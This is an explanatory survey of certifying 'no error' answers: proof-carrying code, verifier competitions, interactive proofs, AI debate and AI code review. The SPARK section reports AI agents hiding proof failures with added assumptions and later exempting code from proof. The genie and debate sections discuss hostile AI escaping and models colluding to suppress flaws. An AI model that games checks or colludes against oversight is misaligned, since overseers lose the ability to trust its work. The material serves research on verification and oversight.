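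## Programs delivered with a proof that an error cannot occur

The certificates in the last few sections mostly prove that a formula has no solution. Someone about to run a stranger's program needs a certificate about the program itself, such as a proof that it never reads memory it shouldn't. In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out how to supply one.

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) considered an operating system that lets applications install small programs in its kernel, the core that can reach all of the machine's memory. These programs run fast, but a faulty one can damage everything else. A digital signature would identify a program's author, but even trusted authors make mistakes.

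In proof-carrying code, the recipient publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what foreign code may do. The producer writes a program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the program with the proof. The recipient checks the proof once and can then run the program at full speed as often as necessary.

In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table with two memory words for each user, a tag and some data. A user's code may read both words of its own entry, but may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. Suppose the code reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise writes to the data word. A tool works backwards through the instructions and collects the conditions that make each one safe:

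- The tag must be readable.
- If the tag is not zero, the data word must be writable.

Both conditions follow from the policy, so the producer can prove them. If the programmer forgets to test the tag, the second condition becomes that the data word must be writable whatever the tag is. This doesn't follow from the policy, so the producer has no valid proof to send.

The recipient recomputes the conditions from the program that arrived, so an attacker can't use a valid proof about some other program. If the attacker changes the program and the proof so that they still match, the changed program also obeys the policy. Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the recipient has to trust only the simple algorithm that checks proofs and the soundness of the policy.

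Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. Checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters ran faster than filters made safe in other ways because they needed no extra safety checks while running. Producing the proofs was the difficult part. Necula and Lee automated it for their filters, which contained no loops, but they regarded producing proofs as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

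### One loop and its invariant

A program without loops has a limited number of paths, and a tool can go through them all. A loop may repeat any number of times, so in Necula's system the producer supplies an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches a particular point, for each loop.

Suppose an array a has n entries, numbered from a[0] to a[n - 1], and this loop adds them up:

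```
i = 0
while i ≠ n:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

A programmer who thinks the last entry is a[n] might write the test as "i ≠ n + 1". A single run with n = 3 is a witness for this bug, because the faulty loop reads a[0], a[1], a[2] and then a[3], which is past the end of the array.

The correct loop has no such run, but testing cannot establish this for every n. The certificate is the invariant "i lies between 0 and n", which has to be true each time the program reaches the loop's test. It must pass three checks:

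- **It holds at the start.** At that point i is 0, and n is at least 0 because it is a length.
- **Each step preserves it.** If the loop continues, i lies between 0 and n but is not n, so it is at most n - 1. Adding 1 gives at most n.
- **It rules out the bad read.** The program reads a[i] only when i lies between 0 and n and is not n. So i is at most n - 1, and a[i] exists.

None of the checks depends on how many times the loop runs, so together they cover arrays of every length. Each check is a small arithmetic problem that an SMT solver can settle.

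The faulty loop has no invariant that passes all three checks, because an invariant must be true in every run, and i does reach n before a read. "i lies between 0 and n" fails the second check, because i can now go from n to n + 1. The weaker "i lies between 0 and n + 1" passes the first two but fails the third, because it allows the program to read a[n].

A failed check doesn't show that the program is faulty. For the correct loop, the invariant "i is at least 0" is true and passes the first two checks, but it fails the third because it doesn't exclude a value such as n + 5. Finding a strong enough invariant can be very hard, even though checking one is easy.

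### Scoring "no bug" answers at SV-COMP

The annual Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, tests automatic tools called verifiers. Each task consists of a program, a property to check, and an expected answer. A verifier that reports a bug usually has to supply a violation witness, which describes a run with the error. The counterpart for "no bug" is a correctness witness, which contains invariants and is therefore a kind of certificate. Other programs, called validators, then try to confirm the witness, and one confirmation is enough.

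Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, give the points for each answer, which have been the same since 2021:

| Answer | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "No bug" | +2 | -32 |
| "Bug" | +1 | -16 |

A correct answer that requires a witness earns no points unless a validator confirms the witness. One wrong "no bug" answer cancels the points from sixteen correct ones, so guessing "no bug" raises a verifier's expected score only if more than 94% of its guesses are right.

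The 2026 competition had 36,402 tasks with C programs. It also introduced a category that counts only "no bug" answers, in which UAutomizer, Goblint and Mopsa won the medals. The table also includes the other two medallists from the overall ranking, with their bug reports subtracted from their totals.

| Verifier | Right and scored | Right but unconfirmed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 11,686 | 167 | 3 |
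| Goblint | 10,364 | 352 | 0 |
| Mopsa | 9,766 | 26 | 0 |
| CPAchecker | 13,964 | 476 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 8,780 | 295 | 3 |

CPAchecker gave the most correct answers in this category but won no medal because the final score weights each group of tasks equally, whatever its size.

The published totals for 2025 combine bug reports and "no bug" answers. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) reports that UAutomizer, which also won overall that year, gave 16,677 correct answers that scored, 196 that no validator confirmed, and eight wrong "no bug" answers. Its totals for 2026 were 16,550, 736 and three. Most of the 736 unconfirmed answers were bug reports.

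These error rates are very low, but they come from some of the best tools on a public set of programs. Teams can run their verifiers on the programs beforehand and correct mistakes before submitting, so the rates could well be higher on unfamiliar code. Other entrants had higher error rates. JBMC won the 2026 Java category despite giving 13 wrong "no bug" answers, and iekke came third in the category for multithreaded programs with 22.

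Some answers also scored without being confirmed by a validator. The competition required no correctness witnesses for several kinds of task, including memory safety, termination and programs with several threads, because the witness formats or the validators were not ready. This exemption covers the array loop, since reading past the end of an array is a memory-safety error. According to SV-COMP (2026), 1,989 of the 4,145 tasks in the main memory-safety category had no error, and a verifier could earn full points on them by answering "no bug" without a witness. From 2027, SV-COMP will require validation of correctness witnesses for termination and for some properties of programs with several threads.

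A validator's confirmation is weaker evidence than acceptance by a verified LRAT checker. In 2026, a verifier had no supported way to declare that its invariants pass the second check on their own, so a validator may have had to find part of the proof itself. Doing so takes much of the machinery of a verifier, and UAutomizer, CPAchecker, Goblint and Mopsa all compete in both roles. The organisers cut the time limit for validating a correctness witness from 15 minutes to five to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem.

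Validators also make mistakes. In 2026 they received 105,754 correctness witnesses that counted towards their scores. The winning validator, UAutomizer, settled 74,061 of them but wrongly confirmed 11. CPAchecker wrongly confirmed two and wrongly rejected 16. For most witnesses, the organisers determined the correct verdict by a vote among the validators, with at least three quarters in agreement, so these counts would not include an error that most validators share.

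### Proved software that was still wrong

At SV-COMP, the organisers choose the property that each verifier must check. In ordinary software development, somebody has to decide what to prove. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), on the Ada/SPARK project mentioned in the previous section, shows how much depends on this choice.

AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for proof. The tool GNATprove turned the required properties into 49,280 proof obligations, small claims like the three checks on the loop. All were proved, most with the help of SMT solvers. About a tenth concerned a data structure that a person had written. For the rest, a human supervisor directed and reviewed the work but wrote no code or proofs.

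The proofs varied in strength. For the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key exchange, GNATprove proved that the code computes the specified function. For newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers, and for network protocols such as TLS and SSH, it mainly showed the absence of run-time errors such as overflows, reads past the end of an array and uses of uninitialized variables. Code without these errors can still compute the wrong result, for example by adding up the wrong array.

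Two defects survived. One was in FrodoKEM, a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on a secret key, which comes in several sizes. One step packs a message into a list of numbers, and the size determines how many bits go into each number. The agents' code always used two bits, which is right only for the smallest size. The code met every proof obligation and matched the official test values for the smallest size. The test values for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

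The other defect was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The standard derives each encryption key by hashing four items in a fixed order:

- The standard's order is K, H, X, session identifier.
- The agent's order was K, X, H, session identifier.

Again, every proof obligation passed. The opening handshake also seemed to work, because it depends on H but not on the derived keys. The first encrypted message then failed in a test against OpenSSH, a separately written implementation. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have missed the mistake, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

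GNATprove had proved that both programs were free of run-time errors, and neither defect is a run-time error, so neither contradicts what it proved. A fuller specification would have helped only if it was correct, and an agent that misreads a standard when writing code may misread it the same way when writing the specification. The official test values and OpenSSH were useful because other people had produced them from their own reading of the standards.

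Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish specifications that a prover can read directly, so that a key derivation in the wrong order would fail a proof obligation. He also suggests having independent agents each implement the same standard and comparing their implementations.

Some security properties don't concern a program's output. For example, a program that encrypts correctly can still reveal its key through small differences in running time. Philipp checked some of the code for such leaks with two timing tools, but a clean result from them doesn't prove that there are none.

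A count of proved obligations also leaves out code the prover never examined. After a new rule stopped the agent from adding assumptions to hide failures, the agent began marking parts of the code as exempt from proof. Some code, such as code that handles network connections, legitimately needs to be exempt, so a complete ban would not work and a person has to review each exemption. Someone who receives proved software should ask for the list of exempt code as well as the list of proved properties.

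The project does suggest that producing proofs, the main obstacle in 1996, is becoming much less laborious. For FrodoKEM, a junior developer needed about six weeks to write a comparable program and prove it free of run-time errors, while supervising the agents took about six hours. Philipp estimates that the agents cut labour by a factor of 20 to 40, but this rests on a single comparison.

### Proofs attached to AI answers

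In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose proof-carrying output, which extends proof-carrying code from programs to the answers of AI systems. An authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule that takes an input and an answer and returns yes or no. The AI system supplies its answer with a machine-checkable proof that the rule returns yes. The user then checks the proof with an independent program.

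Before acting on the answer, the user also records a cryptographic commitment in a ledger that nobody can alter. The commitment fixes the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the version of the checking program and the time, but doesn't reveal any of them. The user reveals the proof only if there is an audit.

The ledger lets an auditor establish later what the user relied on and when, and the user cannot deny it. It doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. Necula and Lee needed no cryptography, because a valid proof is equally good whoever sends it.

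Avni and colleagues built working examples for calculating tax, checking whether a self-driving car followed the rules, and making recommendations transparent. The method covers rules that a program can always decide, in which "for every" ranges over a limited set or a limited stretch of time. This includes some negative answers, such as "At no moment in this recording was the car less than two metres from another vehicle", but not the same claim about all the car's future journeys.

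The proposal makes three large exclusions: free-form text, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the published rule. In the tax example, a proof can establish that the tax is right for the income declared, but the claim that there was no other income, which is itself a negative answer, is assumed without a certificate.

### What an accurate system must leave unanswered

A system that answers only when it has a proof must sometimes answer "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved that this has an unavoidable cost. Their theorem, presented at the conference FORC in 2026, concerns three properties:

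- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if its users assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person can prove the answer to a question, the system has at least some chance of answering it too.

No system can have all three properties. The third is much stricter than the everyday meaning of "human-level", because a system that misses even one question a person can settle does not have it.

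The main proof is about whether a program stops on every input. "Yes" is a negative answer here, since it means that no input makes the program run forever. Call the system A. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G, whose input is some program P together with a record of A's work on P. G does the following:

1. It checks whether the record is a genuine run of A that ends in the answer "P always stops". If not, G stops.
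2. If so, G runs P on the same input that G received, waits for the result, and returns a different one.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs only programs that A has correctly declared to stop. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove in a few lines that G always stops.

But A can never give this answer. Suppose it did, and somebody gave G its own code together with the record of A's run. G would confirm that the record is genuine, run itself on the same input, and return a result different from its own, which is impossible. A also can't answer that G sometimes runs forever, because that would be false, so it has to answer "don't know".

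The same kind of argument applies to whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful, provided that A itself always stops and never enters such a state. It also shows that any accurate, trusted system that makes no random choices will answer "don't know" to some planning problem, even though there is a short proof that no sequence of moves reaches the goal. The limit remains when small errors are allowed. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that give probabilities accurate to within 0.25.

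Accuracy in this sense is what earlier sections called soundness. The theorem therefore rules out a sound system that its users trust and that can settle everything they can prove. This doesn't show that people reason better than machines, because the users' proof about G depends on their assumption that A is accurate. Adding that assumption to A doesn't solve the problem, because it creates a new system with its own version of G.

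Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that this is a worst-case result and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. G is a very unusual program, built to examine the system that is judging it. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, somewhat speculatively, that programs that call the AI system in this way may become less far-fetched as such systems become more general. The theorem still allows a system to prove the array loop safe, and a checker to accept the users' short proof about G with "A is accurate" listed as an assumption. When a verifier answers "don't know" about ordinary code, the more likely reason is that it ran out of time or could not find a strong enough invariant.

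## Checking a negative answer by questioning the prover

A certificate lets a reader check an answer alone, but some negative answers have no certificate short enough to read. A reader may still be able to check such an answer by questioning the prover. Paul Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, considered an extreme case in which the prover is brilliant and hostile.

Christiano imagines a hostile AI as a genie in a bottle. The genie wants to destroy civilisation, but it cares even more about its own fate, and its owner can either release it into another world or destroy it. The owner wants a proof of some theorem, but reading one written by the genie is dangerous because even a valid proof could contain a message that manipulates the reader. A filter therefore checks whatever the genie writes and, after exactly ten minutes, reports only whether it was a valid proof.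 The owner releases the genie if it was and destroys it if it wasn't.

The owner can extract a whole proof from these one-word reports. The owner asks one genie for a proof one symbol long, a new genie for a proof two symbols long, and so on until one succeeds. The owner then asks more genies for a proof of that length that starts with 0, or with 1, and each report settles another symbol. The result is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs the genies can find, so no genie has chosen the proof's wording.

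A genie cannot give a false "yes" because the filter requires a valid proof, but it can give a false "no" by writing nonsense when it knows a proof. The filter cannot distinguish this genie from one that tried and failed. Since only the threat of punishment makes a "no" believable, the owner has to destroy both.

Readers objected that the genies might coordinate, even without communicating, if each could predict how the others would reason. Each could answer "no" unless the proof contained a message that would help some later genie escape. Christiano first replied that no genie would sacrifice itself for the rest, because each cares most about its own release. He later conceded the point in a note in the post: "This scheme doesn't work at all."

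The scheme depends on the genies' goals. But since the early 1990s, computer scientists have known how to question a prover about a "no" answer in a way that is very likely to expose a lie, whatever the prover's goals.

### The sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol checks a claim about how many solutions a formula has. For an unsatisfiable formula, the claim is that there are none. Take the four-clause formula about x and y from the first section, and write 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false:

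| Clause | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| x or y | 1 - (1 - x)(1 - y) |
| x or not-y | 1 - (1 - x)y |
| not-x or y | 1 - x(1 - y) |
| not-x or not-y | 1 - xy |

Let P(x, y) be the product of all four. It equals 1 for an assignment that satisfies every clause and 0 for any other, so the sum of P over the four assignments is the number of solutions. The prover claims that this sum is 0.

The checker could add up four values itself, but not 2^300. It relies instead on the fact that P also has a value when x and y are numbers such as 3, which mean nothing as truth values. The exchange goes like this:

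1. The prover adds P(x, 0) and P(x, 1), leaving x open, and sends the result, 2x(1 - x). The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 0.
2. The checker draws a random value for x, say 3. The prover's polynomial gives 2 × 3 × (-2) = -12, so the prover is now committed to the claim that P(3, 0) + P(3, 1) = -12.
3. The prover sends P(3, y), which is 36y⁴ - 72y³ + 17y² + 19y - 6. The checker finds that it gives -6 at y = 0 and -6 at y = 1, which add up to -12.
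4. The checker draws a random value for y, say 2. The prover's polynomial gives 100. The checker then puts x = 3 and y = 2 into the four clause polynomials and multiplies the results: (-1) × 5 × 4 × (-5) = 100. The values match, so it accepts.

The checker has calculated P only once, at a point that isn't even an assignment.

If we remove the last clause, the formula has one solution, with x and y both true, and the correct first polynomial is 2x - x². A prover who claims that there are no solutions can't send this polynomial, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, not 0. If the prover sends 2x - 2x² instead, the false polynomial agrees with the correct one only at x = 0. If the checker then draws 3, the prover has committed to -12, but the correct value is -3, so the prover has to lie again about the next polynomial. At the end the checker calculates P itself and discovers the lie, unless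 one of its draws was a value where the false and correct polynomials agree. This works only if the prover sends each polynomial before learning the next random number.

Two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at at most d values. Both sides calculate modulo a prime, such as 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101, so that there is a fixed set of numbers to draw from. In the example, -12 becomes 89 and 100 stays the same. With four clauses, P has degree at most 4 in each variable, so a false polynomial passes a round with probability at most 4/101. Over two rounds, the chance of fooling the checker is at most 8/101, or about 8%. With the prime 2^61 - 1, it is less than one in 10^17. The prime must also exceed the number of possible solutions, because a formula with exactly 101 solutions would seem to have none modulo 101.

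### IP = PSPACE and the work of the prover

For a formula with 300 variables, the checker needs only 300 rounds and one calculation of P. But the prover's first polynomial is a sum over 2^299 assignments. A prover with no faster method than adding them up could never finish.

Adi Shamir published the general theorem, IP = PSPACE, in 1992. IP contains the questions for which a prover can convince a checker that has limited time and uses random numbers. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with limited memory, however long it takes. Here "limited" means at most a fixed power of the question's length. Unsatisfiability is in PSPACE, so every unsatisfiable formula has a short interactive proof, even if NP and coNP differ and some of these formulas have no short written certificate.

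The checker has to accept a small probability of error, but repeating the exchange can make it as small as needed. The honest prover may need exponential time, which is unavoidable for some questions in PSPACE unless a computer can answer every question in PSPACE quickly.

### Interactive proofs for real solvers

The provers in the classic protocols work through the truth table, which makes them impractical for checking real solvers. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) describes a protocol built around binary decision diagrams, which represent a formula as a compact chart of yes/no decisions. Some solvers already use these diagrams to count solutions. The polynomials the prover needs correspond to intermediate steps in building the diagrams, so the prover can answer the checker's questions without using the truth table.

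The tool, blic, solves formulas with "for every" and "there exists" over true/false variables. It solved 96 of 172 competition problems within ten minutes each, while three established solvers solved 98, 91 and 87. Running the prover's side of the protocol added about 2.8 times the time needed to build the diagrams. On these problems, the checker's chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most about one in 800 million.

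The savings are clearest on a puzzle about placing dominoes, where Couillard and colleagues compared blic with PGBDDQ, a solver that writes conventional proofs. These are the results for the largest version with a negative answer:

| | blic | PGBDDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Solving and certifying | 25 seconds | 80 minutes |
| Data sent to the checker | 133 MiB | 7,468 MiB |
| Checking | 1 second | 91 minutes |

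PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python, a slow language, which exaggerates the differences in time. Decision diagrams also scale poorly to large numbers of variables, so most SAT solvers don't use them.

*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary resolution proof instead. The prover encodes the whole proof in three polynomials. One lists the clauses, and the other two record which earlier clauses each new one came from. A step is correct if the new clause can never be false while both its parents are true. For the step from "x or y" and "x or not-y" to "x", the product of the two parents' polynomials and 1 - x must be 0 for every assignment. The checker uses random values, as in sumcheck, to test this condition for all the steps together without reading the proof.

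In tests on 2,890 formulas with up to 250 variables, all but 16 runs finished within an hour. On the larger formulas, the checker was about a thousand times faster than a conventional resolution checker. But the prover took about 150 times as long as the solver took to find the proof. The method doesn't yet work for DRAT proofs.

The protocol also needs two provers who cannot communicate, or one whose answers never depend on earlier questions. A prover who remembers the earlier questions could adjust its answers to fit each new one. The checker cannot confirm that two provers are really separate, so Czerner and colleagues consider such protocols suitable for catching errors but not for defending against an attacker. Their program also trusts, without testing, that the solver's answers come from polynomials of the right form. That trust may be reasonable for a solver whose code is public,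 but less so for an AI that might be deceptive.

### Checking a proof without seeing it

A checker can also use questions to verify a proof that the prover wants to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that a claim is true without revealing why. A company might want one because a proof of unsatisfiability can expose a commercial solver's search strategy or sensitive details of a product's design.

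ZKUNSAT, a protocol by Luo and colleagues, does this for resolution proofs. The prover first commits to every clause in the proof, which hides the clauses from the checker and stops the prover from changing them later. The protocol again encodes the clauses as polynomials. By testing equations between the committed polynomials, the checker can confirm that each clause follows from earlier ones and that the last is empty.

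ZKUNSAT often ran out of memory. It sealed the result of every resolution step, including intermediate results that were not needed again. One line of a solver's proof can stand for a long chain of these steps. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) checks a whole chain at once and seals only its result. Because the lengths of the chains would reveal something about the proof, the method makes every chain 16 steps long, splitting longer ones and padding shorter ones with steps that change nothing.

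They tested this on 510 proofs for formulas from the 2002 SAT Competition, with 32 gigabytes of memory for the prover. The number of proofs verified rose from 220 to 357. It was 339 with chains of 32 steps, because the extra padding made more runs exceed the time limit of about seven hours. Recent competition formulas tend to have much larger proofs, so fewer would succeed.

The checker still learns the formula, the number of chains and the size of the largest clause. It also has to process every chain, so this protocol provides secrecy but doesn't make checking faster than reading the proof.

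### Debate between two AI models

All these protocols need a question stated in mathematics. Whether a contract contains an unfair clause depends on human judgement, and a lawyer can't give a verdict when a true-or-false variable is set to a number such as 3. IP = PSPACE does not hold in general when answering the question involves consulting a black box, such as a person.

Adding a second prover that argues against the first gets around this problem. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. One model gives an answer, such as "this code has no flaw", and another is rewarded for convincing a judge that the answer is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for code. The second model claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces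 the calculation, and the second disputes one step, a library call. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version is different, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved that a judge with limited time can settle every question in PSPACE this way, even when the answer depends on a black box. Their theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and they acknowledged that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Chen, Kalai and Xi (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026) add that using debate in practice requires two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of which is telling the truth.

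Refuting a lie can be much harder. Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it has no factors. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both sides know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But the honest debater can't identify a false one without factoring the number, for which no fast method is publicly known, and it loses if it picks the wrong range. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which arose naturally in earlier experiments, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

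### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid obfuscation is to forbid claims that summarise a lot of unseen work. In the protocols from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the first debater writes out its complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The second names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computing time than it would to work through the argument alone, and it can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

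This requires an argument that a person with enough patience could check in full, and debaters that can predict human judgements very accurately. The theorem allows people's answers to vary at random, but not to be systematically wrong. The conclusion also must not be too sensitive to individual answers. If shifting the probability of each answer by one percentage point can shift the probability of the conclusion by up to K points, the number of judgements needed grows with K².

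The number of judgements doesn't grow, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol requires roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The theorem is about growth, and a more careful analysis could presumably reduce this figure, but the protocol is not yet practical with human judges.

The first debater may also have to propose a solution, which both the opponent and the judge then see. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that such evidence cannot be kept hidden in a broad class of protocols that consult a black box, and extends the result to debates in which the honest opponent is efficient.

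### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, lets a debater summarise but changes the opponent's task. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim. If Alice named the right direction, her reward is larger the further off Bob's probability was.

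In a simple version of the factoring example, exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor, but that at least one certainly does contain one. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably point to a bad estimate, and she gets little reward for her false claim.

According to the theorem, for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can counter her using a limited multiple of her computing power. This multiple grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, one factor in the formula is about a billion, so each round can have only a few subclaims. An honest Alice can win if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the co-authors found and corrected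 the error.

Under the corrected definition, an argument has stability ρ if giving each subclaim a probability of at most ε of being wrong makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Consider a program with ten parts:

- **"There is a bug in part 4."** The conclusion that the program has a bug depends on one subclaim, so ρ is 1.
- **"None of the ten parts has a bug."** Each part might have a 10% chance of containing a bug, arranged so that exactly one part always does. The conclusion is then certainly wrong, so ρ is 10.

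The difference between positive and negative answers therefore also appears in debate. The protocol takes less work than checking the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, which isn't the case for a plain list of clean parts. Alice needs overlapping evidence, such as many tests that would each expose the same bug. If her only argument is fragile, the protocol rejects it even when her conclusion is true.

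Chen and colleagues run into the same difficulty without a second debater. In their protocols, a judge questions a single prover and spot-checks a few of the human judgements involved. One group of these protocols works only if changing a small share of those judgements would not change the result. That group suits a question such as whether most studies support a treatment, but not "no clause in this contract is harmful", where a single changed judgement reverses the answer. Earlier work had already proved that no efficient single-prover protocol exists for completely general questions that depend on a black box.

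### When the opponent finds nothing

Experiments on debate have mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report "some positive signs" that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard datasets. The right answers in these datasets are known, so the judgements are easy to score, but the results are weaker evidence about code or contracts in which nobody knows whether there is a flaw.

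In the 2023 proposal, people judge debates only during training. Once the models are in use, the user trusts the first model's answer unless the second model objects, so in practice "no flaw" means that the second model didn't report one.

This is good evidence if the second model would probably have found a flaw and would have reported it. The theorems assume that the honest debater is able enough to meet the first condition, but two real models may miss the same flaws. A reward for exposing flaws is meant to meet the second, but it works only if the model cares about the reward more than anything it could gain by keeping quiet. The objection to the genie scheme applies here too, since two copies of one model might each predict that the other will cooperate. The sumcheck protocol doesn't have this weakness, because its bound on the chance of error holds for every possible prover.

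Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average score to tell whether training has succeeded. If it stays above a known threshold, her answers should mostly be right. But this holds only if Bob has learned to play close to his best against her, because she could also score high if Bob is too weak to challenge her false claims.

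## AI code reviewers that must write out their case

Having a single model write out its argument in a fixed form makes gaps easier to see. This is simpler than a debate, in which a second model searches for flaws in the first one's answer. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) applied this written form to a common question in code review, whether two patches, or changes, to the same program have the same effect.

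No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same on every input, so the paper narrows the question. It counts two patches as equivalent if each test in the project's test suite either passes with both or fails with both. "Different" is a positive answer, and its witness is a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. "Equivalent" is a negative answer because it means the suite contains no such test.

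A test suite is finite, so anyone can settle the question by running it with each patch. Ugare and Chandra used such runs to get the correct answers for their experiments. But setting up every project to run its tests is expensive, especially when developers train an AI on large numbers of patches. Ugare and Chandra therefore let their reviewer, an AI agent, read the project's files, including the tests, but not run them.

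### The template and a hidden function

The reviewer's instructions include a template, which in shortened form looks like this:

```
Premises:    patch 1 changes [...], patch 2 changes [...]
             the tests check [...]
Each test:   with patch 1: [pass/fail], because [trace]
             with patch 2: [pass/fail], because [trace]
             outcome: [same/different]
Then either: counterexample: test [name], because [...]
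        or:  no counterexample exists, because [...]
Answer:      [equivalent/not equivalent]
```

A trace is a step-by-step account of what the code does during the test.

One of the examples comes from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. A function that prints the last two digits of a year went wrong for years before 1000, and two patches tried to fix it:

```
Patch 1:  format(year, "04d"), last two characters only
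Patch 2:  remainder of year / 100, written with two digits
```

For the year 476, patch 2 divides by 100, keeps the remainder and prints 76. Patch 1 seems to pad the year to 0476 and keep the last two characters, which also gives 76. Without the template, the reviewer concluded that the patches were equivalent.

This is wrong because the same file defines its own `format` function at line 340, and Python uses a file's own functions before the built-in ones. The claim would be right for the built-in `format`, but the file's version takes a date. When it receives the number 476, it tries to look up the day and crashes.

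With the template, the reviewer had to trace the call, so it looked up the definition and found the problem. It then named a test that fails with patch 1 and passes with patch 2. A sceptic can run that test or open the file at line 340.

### Fewer false alarms, but similar numbers of missed differences

For their main experiment, Ugare and Chandra collected 170 pairs of patches that AI agents had written for the same bugs. They chose difficult pairs, including many in which the patches look alike but only one works. With the template, the accuracy of the reviewer, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 78.2% to 88.8%, but it took about 2.8 times as many steps.

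The published percentages correspond to 100 equivalent pairs and 70 different ones, which gives these numbers of errors:

| Error | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pair called different | 22 | 7 |
| Different pair called equivalent | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 37 | 19 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On the pairs that differed, accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 82.9%, a gain of three pairs, which could easily be chance. The reviewer still called about one in six of the differing pairs equivalent. About one in nine "equivalent" answers with a completed template were wrong, though this share depends on the mix of pairs.

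When the reviewer missed a difference, it was usually because it had not followed every relevant path through the code or had overlooked one of the conditions a test checks.

In a second experiment, closer to practical use, the reviewer compared 200 patches by another AI agent, half of them correct, with the developers' own fixes. The template raised accuracy from 87.0% to 93.0% with Opus 4.5, and from 84.5% to 91.5% with the smaller model Sonnet 4.5. These figures do not show how many of the errors were bad patches called good, which are worse for someone relying on the review than good patches called bad.

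Ugare and Chandra found three main causes for the errors that Opus 4.5 still made with the template:

- It assumed what a function did without tracing it fully, despite the instructions.
- It guessed the behaviour of outside libraries from their functions' names when it could not see the source code.
- It noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that no test would be affected.

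### Why a completed template is not a certificate

Ugare and Chandra's method relies on a template in the prompt, and no program checks whether the model followed it or whether its traces are true. They write that the method acts "as a certificate: the agent cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", but the first cause of error they list is a reviewer that skipped part of the tracing. They also acknowledge that their certificates "lack the automated checkability of fully formal approaches".

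Even the full template lets the reviewer omit traces for tests that already passed before the bug was fixed, unless the patches could affect those tests differently. The reviewer decides which tests those are, so "the other tests are unaffected" is another negative claim without evidence.

A completed template helps a human reader, who can spot an empty field or a claim that cites no code. A false trace is much harder to spot. In the Django example, the reviewer could have filled in every field while falsely writing that `format` pads the year to 0476.

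A thorough argument can also be wrong. In another experiment, a model had to decide whether a program needed its check for a missing build directory. The model traced five functions, found a case in which the directory could be missing, and answered that the check was necessary. It had overlooked later code that already handles this case, so the answer was wrong even if all five traces were accurate.

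Ugare and Chandra scored only the final answers, because judging the reasoning would have required experts. Their results therefore don't show how often a correct answer came with a faulty argument. Even a correct verdict of "equivalent" applies only to the tests in the suite. If 476 were the only year tested, a patch that always printed 76 would count as equivalent to patch 2.

### Enforcing the template with a program

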